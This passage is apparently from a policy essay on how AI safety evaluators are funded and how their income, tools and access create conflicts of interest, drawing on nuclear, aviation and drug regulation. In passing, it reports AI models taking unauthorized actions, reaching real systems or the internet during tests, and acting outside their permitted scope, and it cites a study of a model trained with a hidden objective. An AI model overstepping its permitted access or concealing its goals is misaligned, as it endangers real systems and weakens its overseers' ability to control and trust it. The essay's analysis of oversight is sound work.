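The IAEA has kept both duties, promotion and verification. Its 2026 budget includes €47.7 million for a programme that supports nuclear power and science, and €171.4 million for verification. WAM's *'World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy'* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told members in September that nuclear capacity could more than triple by 2060, and mentioned AI data centres as one possible use.

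This conflict is milder than the AEC's, because the agency does not license reactors. It can promote nuclear power in a country and still have reason to find out whether that country is making a bomb. Many countries also accept inspections partly because they get help with power, medicine and farming in return. If the agency gave up promotion, it might become more impartial but lose some of the goodwill that gets its inspectors in.

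Under this bargain, the IAEA's success at promoting nuclear power gives its inspectors more work, while members hold the budget flat. The agency already applies safeguards to a record amount of material and expects much more if countries build the reactors they have promised. An international AI body that offered poorer countries access to models in exchange for inspections should tie its inspection budget to the number of sites it has to check.

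### Ministries that want AI to succeed

Britain and the United States have put their AI evaluators in departments with a duty to promote business. Britain's DSIT aims to get British firms to build and adopt more AI, and the American centre's latest name includes both "standards" and "innovation".

AISI can't license models, so its ministers can't make it approve a dangerous one the way the AEC approved the reactor near Detroit. But they could discourage it from studying a subject that might upset an investor. A department that wants AI to succeed also has some reason to support honest testing, since a serious accident could turn the public against the technology.

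The conflict is sharper when a government owns part of a company. France's public investment bank holds shares in Mistral, the country's leading model developer, and a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI. Suppose a government owns 10% of a developer worth £50 billion, and its own institute publishes a report that lowers the share price by 5%. The government would lose £250 million on paper, about four times AISI's yearly budget. The institute's staff would know this, which could make them more lenient even if nobody ordered them to be.

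A government can reduce the problem by putting the shares and the evaluator under different ministers, and by letting the evaluator publish without permission from either. But both ministers still serve under the same prime minister or president, who will have an interest in the result if the investment is important enough.

### Would its own income make a state evaluator independent?

The AEC's history is a good argument for separate income. The reactor developers would have found it much harder to put the breeder first if safety research had been paid for by a fund they couldn't touch. Control of the budget also lets a minister weaken an evaluator quietly, by freezing its grant while inflation and resignations reduce what it can do, without ever mentioning the unwelcome report. Separate income removes that option and forces ministers to use methods that outsiders are more likely to notice.

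Those methods are still powerful. The president dismissed an NRC commissioner despite the agency's fee income, and officials stopped the American AI centre's publications without cutting its budget. A legislature can also change an evaluator's duties, as Congress did with the NRC's mission statement.

Separate income can also weaken oversight. Legislators who vote on an evaluator's budget each year can ask why it missed a risk or spent so much, but an evaluator with its own fund can more easily ignore them. Regular public audits and legislative hearings could replace some of that scrutiny without returning control of the money to ministers.

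Other legal protections would have to cover what a levy can't. The law could give the director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for misconduct. It could require ministers to put any instruction about a report in writing and to publish that instruction unless secrecy is necessary. It could also give the evaluator a right to test models.

These protections work least well for the tests that only a state can run. A laboratory that checks whether a model reveals bioweapons secrets needs staff with security clearances, which the government can withdraw. The government also decides which secrets the laboratory may use to write its questions, and it can classify the results. A small committee of legislators and judges with the necessary clearances could review those decisions, but it would need the power to call the laboratory's scientists to testify without asking the minister first.

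## When the checker's income and tools depend on the risky technology

A solar subsidy succeeds when people install more panels and need less help to buy them, but an AI evaluator may do its job best by persuading a developer to hold a model back. If the evaluator's income depends on releases, doing its job well can reduce that income.

The frontier evaluator in the earlier illustration breaks even by selling 60 engagements a year, each contributing £1 million to its fixed costs. Suppose it finds that the newest models can escape from their test environments and advises all ten developers to wait six months. If they agree, it loses 30 engagements and £30 million, half its yearly fixed costs. Congress ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to promote the nuclear industry as well as regulate it. An evaluator with this kind of income would want its industry to grow even without such an order.

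Stopping developers from choosing their own evaluators, the approach tested in the Gujarat experiment, would not remove this conflict. If the central pool that pays evaluators grows and shrinks with AI sales, they still lose income when the whole industry slows down.

### Income in a pause

How much income an evaluator loses during a pause depends on what it charges for. Fees for pre-release tests stop when launches do. A levy on revenue is more reliable because customers keep paying for models already on sale, though it would fall sharply if an accident drove customers away or a government ordered existing models offline. A levy at a fixed percentage of market value could fall even before a pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic was valued at $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, and at around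 $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

Meanwhile, the evaluator may have more work, because someone has to find out why the models misbehaved, check the repairs and judge whether it is safe to resume. It can't do this well if it has dismissed half its staff.

One remedy is a reserve. If an evaluator costs C a year and loses a share s of its income for T years, it needs

reserve = s × C × T

If an evaluator costs £60 million a year to run and its income halves for two years, the shortfall is £60 million, or a full year's budget. The table gives other cases for the same evaluator.

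| What happens | Reserve needed |
|---|---|
| Income stops for six weeks | £7m |
| Income halves for one year | £30m |
| Income halves for two years | £60m |
| Income halves for two years and costs rise by a fifth | £84m |

A new evaluator would need ten years to build the £60 million reserve from a 10% surcharge on its fees, which would bring in £6 million a year. If the pause came after three years, the £18 million saved by then would cover the shortfall for about seven months. A government could promise to make up the difference until the reserve was full. The promise would cost nothing in most years, but the evaluator would still depend on public money if a pause came early.

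The reserve should also be in cash or short-term government bonds. If it were in a fund that tracks the stock market, whatever causes a pause could shrink the evaluator's savings and its income together. Scripps News also reported that a sell-off in AI shares had pushed the main American index into a correction.

A levy can avoid much of this problem if the law fixes the total instead of the rate. The evaluator then bills the industry £60 million every year, whatever the industry's revenue. If revenue halved, the rate would rise only from about 0.08% to about 0.16%. The evaluator would need a reserve mainly to cover late payments and the failure of a large developer.

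### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their own work in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. In September, a research model got limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

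Anthropic had once said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails, but it later paused some AI training (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). At the end of November it announced that it had moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

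These pauses probably barely affected the revenue that a levy would draw on. They were short, and both companies kept selling their existing models. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share offering less than two weeks before it announced the delay, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A pause at one company also doesn't necessarily slow the others, as the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests.

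An evaluator that charges by the job was more exposed. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" after Claude models reached real systems during security tests. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment, so a mistake in one supplier's environment interrupted work for other evaluators too. Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* reports that Anthropic then asked outside testers to isolate their environments, check the configuration before every test and monitor models in real time. A small firm would have had to pay for these controls right after losing several weeks of this work.

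OpenAI's August measures interrupted evaluation as well as training. In its research clusters, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on any work that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Many tests of AI agents have to do this. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving projects to more secure environments, but that a significant number of projects were still waiting to be moved.

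The pauses also created work. OpenAI ran smaller evaluations to decide whether its largest training run could go ahead, and Anthropic planned an independent review of its incidents with METR. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Such work needs trust and deep access, so it tends to go to a few well-known organisations, and a firm that lost routine security testing work may get none of it.

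No one seems to have published figures on how the pauses affected any evaluator's income. METR doesn't charge developers, so it had no fees from them to lose. The evidence from 2026 therefore concerns interrupted work, and the two-year loss of income in the example remains hypothetical.

Amodei wants the law to make pauses more common. He considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he favours blocking the training and deployment of new models until their safeguards are ready. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Congress could let CAISSI, the American government's testing centre, decide when a pause is warranted. A centre with that power should not be funded by a fee for each model it clears, because every pause it ordered would cut its own budget.

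### Working with the developers' own models

Evaluators that use AI to grade answers and read transcripts often rely on models from the companies they assess. METR uses free tokens from developers for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

A theft gives some idea of how much free model access a developer can provide to an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker stole a key to a developer's public models and used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks. METR took so long to notice partly because its own evaluations use huge numbers of tokens. The credits were also free, so METR received no bill, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

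Donated credits make an evaluator look closer to self-sustaining than it is. Suppose it spends £20 million in cash, earns £20 million in fees and uses £5 million of donated credits. Its accounts balance, but its full cost is £25 million, so its money ratio is 0.8. If the donor dislikes a report and withdraws the credits, the evaluator must find £5 million or run fewer tests.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, an evaluator that couldn't score its tests without Claude would be too dependent to assess Anthropic, even if it had never taken money from the company.

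The obvious remedy is to pay for the models. In *Support us*, Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, lists a $600,000 donation for computing from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The thief who stole from METR used as much in three weeks, so a busy evaluator would need far more. Alternatively, the law could require every developer to give credits to a public body, which would share them among evaluators. No developer could then punish a particular evaluator by withdrawing its credits.

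A model that an evaluator pays for can still be a poor marker. If two markers each miss 10% of failures independently, together they miss only 1%. Two models from the same developer may miss the same failures, so together they could still miss nearly 10%. An evaluator should therefore mark tests with a model from another company, or an open-weight model on its own computers, and have people check a sample.

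Access is harder to replace than credits. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had already disclosed some of those ties, including that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic let METR publish without prior approval. That answers part of the complaint, but no law obliges Anthropic to keep working with METR.

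### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the government's description, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI promises £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promises up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

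The companies' contribution is twice the government's, but neither company has promised cash. Credits can't pay a biologist's salary or laboratory rent, so public money has to cover most of those costs. A credit costs its donor less than its face value, because the price of using a model normally includes a profit. The laboratory would have to spend roughly the face value to buy the same service. If both companies withdrew, replacing everything they had promised could cost twice the public contribution.

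Even if no one at OpenAI or Anthropic behaves badly, the laboratory will probably also build its methods around its donors' models, since it can use those for free. After a few years, switching to another supplier could mean rewriting software and repeating experiments.

The laboratory shows how dependence on credits can arise, but it is not evidence that credits would make an evaluator lenient, because it does not evaluate these companies. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, and a developer gains nothing from a vaccine that doesn't work. There could still be a conflict, because the laboratory will study biological risks that AI makes possible and might find that a donor's model had contributed to one.

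A closer comparison is AISI's Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems behave as intended. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services as backers alongside OpenAI and Microsoft. AISI also evaluates models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The project funds research rather than evaluations, and the companies' support may do a lot of good, but AISI should keep that money and the people who administer it separate from the teams that test its donors' models. It could also publish what each company gives, so that outsiders can see if the sums approach the size of its grant.

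### Selling tests of dangerous abilities

A good test of a dangerous ability has to define the ability and measure how close a model is to having it. A developer or government that wanted a model with that ability could run the same test after each round of training and keep the changes that raised the score. The test could help them do this even if it contained no dangerous instructions.

An evaluator with high fixed costs needs to sell tests to more customers, and each customer learns something about its methods. Competition also increases the number of places that hold sensitive material. If each evaluator independently has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year, ten evaluators have nearly a 10% chance of at least one.

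Evaluators also attract thieves. In May 2026, hackers spent weeks probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff. They seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left a way into a database containing some sensitive model data. It believes nobody took any, and has since hired a security lead. A firm on thin margins might put off such a hire, because its customers can't see the difference until something goes wrong.

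Evaluators have sensible ways to restrict access to what they know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. Apollo Research starts every new project at its strictest confidentiality level and expects anyone who wants to share more to justify it. It also refuses to train models for catastrophically dangerous behaviour.

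An evaluator that turns away a suspicious customer loses a fee, and one that keeps its best method secret can't license it to others. Public money or a levy is therefore better suited to funding the most sensitive tests, because it can pay an evaluator to keep a test that would be unwise to sell. A few licensed laboratories could hold the test questions and give developers and officials only the results they need.

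### Years without a verdict

Secrecy makes it harder for buyers to tell whether a test is any good. Their other evidence is the evaluator's record, which is of very little use if the harm is rare.

Suppose a careful auditor's clients each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a careless auditor's clients each have a 0.2% chance. If each auditor has ten clients, the careful one has a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophes among its clients in ten years, and the careless one has an 82% chance. A buyer who can't tell which auditor is which, and sees ten years without a catastrophe from one of them, should raise the probability that it is the careful one only from 50% to about 52.5%.

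Buyers can compare auditors' prices much more easily than the quality of their audits. If a careless auditor charges half as much as a careful one, it will win work for years, and the careful one will have to lower its standards or leave the market. Apollo Research commits to preventing such a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality, but an evaluator that keeps this promise alone may lose contracts.

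The best remedy is to test auditors and record how well they do, without waiting for a disaster. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send inputs and read outputs, failed. A regulator could set auditors similar exercises every year and publish the results. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, but if an auditor keeps missing them, buyers have good reason to hire another.

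Near misses also provide evidence, and there were many in 2026. Anthropic found three serious incidents when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. In a separate exercise, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, according to Diario TI. If controls failed soon after an auditor approved them, a regulator could ask what the auditor had checked.

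Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' work. They also want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to expire when one of them stops being true. Expiry would at least stop a developer from advertising an auditor's approval of an earlier version of its model. It would not show whether the original finding was right, so the assessments of auditors matter more. Those assessments are a public good, so individual buyers are unlikely to pay for them.

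### Boilers, aircraft and medicines

Industries have paid to check dangerous products before, which supports the opposing case. Insurers paid for boiler inspections out of premiums, drug companies pay for much of the FDA's drug work, and taxes on air travel fund much of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In each industry, growth brought in more money for checking.

A financial interest in the industry's growth can even make an evaluator more cautious. An evaluator that expects 20 years of fees has a reason to prevent a disaster that would end them, and it may care more about the industry's future than a developer rushing to launch its next model does. This incentive is weaker when there are several evaluators, because the one that approves a risky release keeps the whole fee but shares the losses from a disaster with the others.

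Industry money hasn't stopped regulators from grounding aircraft. In March 2019 the FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes had killed 346 people. The FAA had left much of the safety work to Boeing's own employees, and it acted later than many other countries. Still, grounding one model did not threaten the FAA's income, because airlines had other aircraft to fly. An AI regulator overseeing ten developers could likewise stop one model without losing much income, but stopping all ten developers would threaten its funding.

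When the pandemic halted most air travel in 2020, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which gets most of its income from charges on the industry, lost much of that income and needed help from the government. So even a long-established system of industry funding may need a public guarantee for a bad enough year.

Like these industries, AI has customers who want reassurance, leading companies that can afford checks, and many failures that will be frequent and small enough to learn from. AI is easier to control than aircraft in one respect, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone within minutes.

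The differences between boilers and AI matter most for the largest risks. Massachusetts regulated boilers 42 years after the explosion on the *Sultana*. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. A fault in a popular model can also appear in thousands of businesses at once, while a bad boiler endangers the people near it.

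Irreversibility is harder to deal with than speed or scale. Regulators of aircraft and medicines learned much of what they know from accidents, after which they could ground the aircraft or withdraw the drug. A model can't be recalled once its weights have left the developer's control, so an evaluator has to act before then, which may mean delaying the launch that its next fee depends on.
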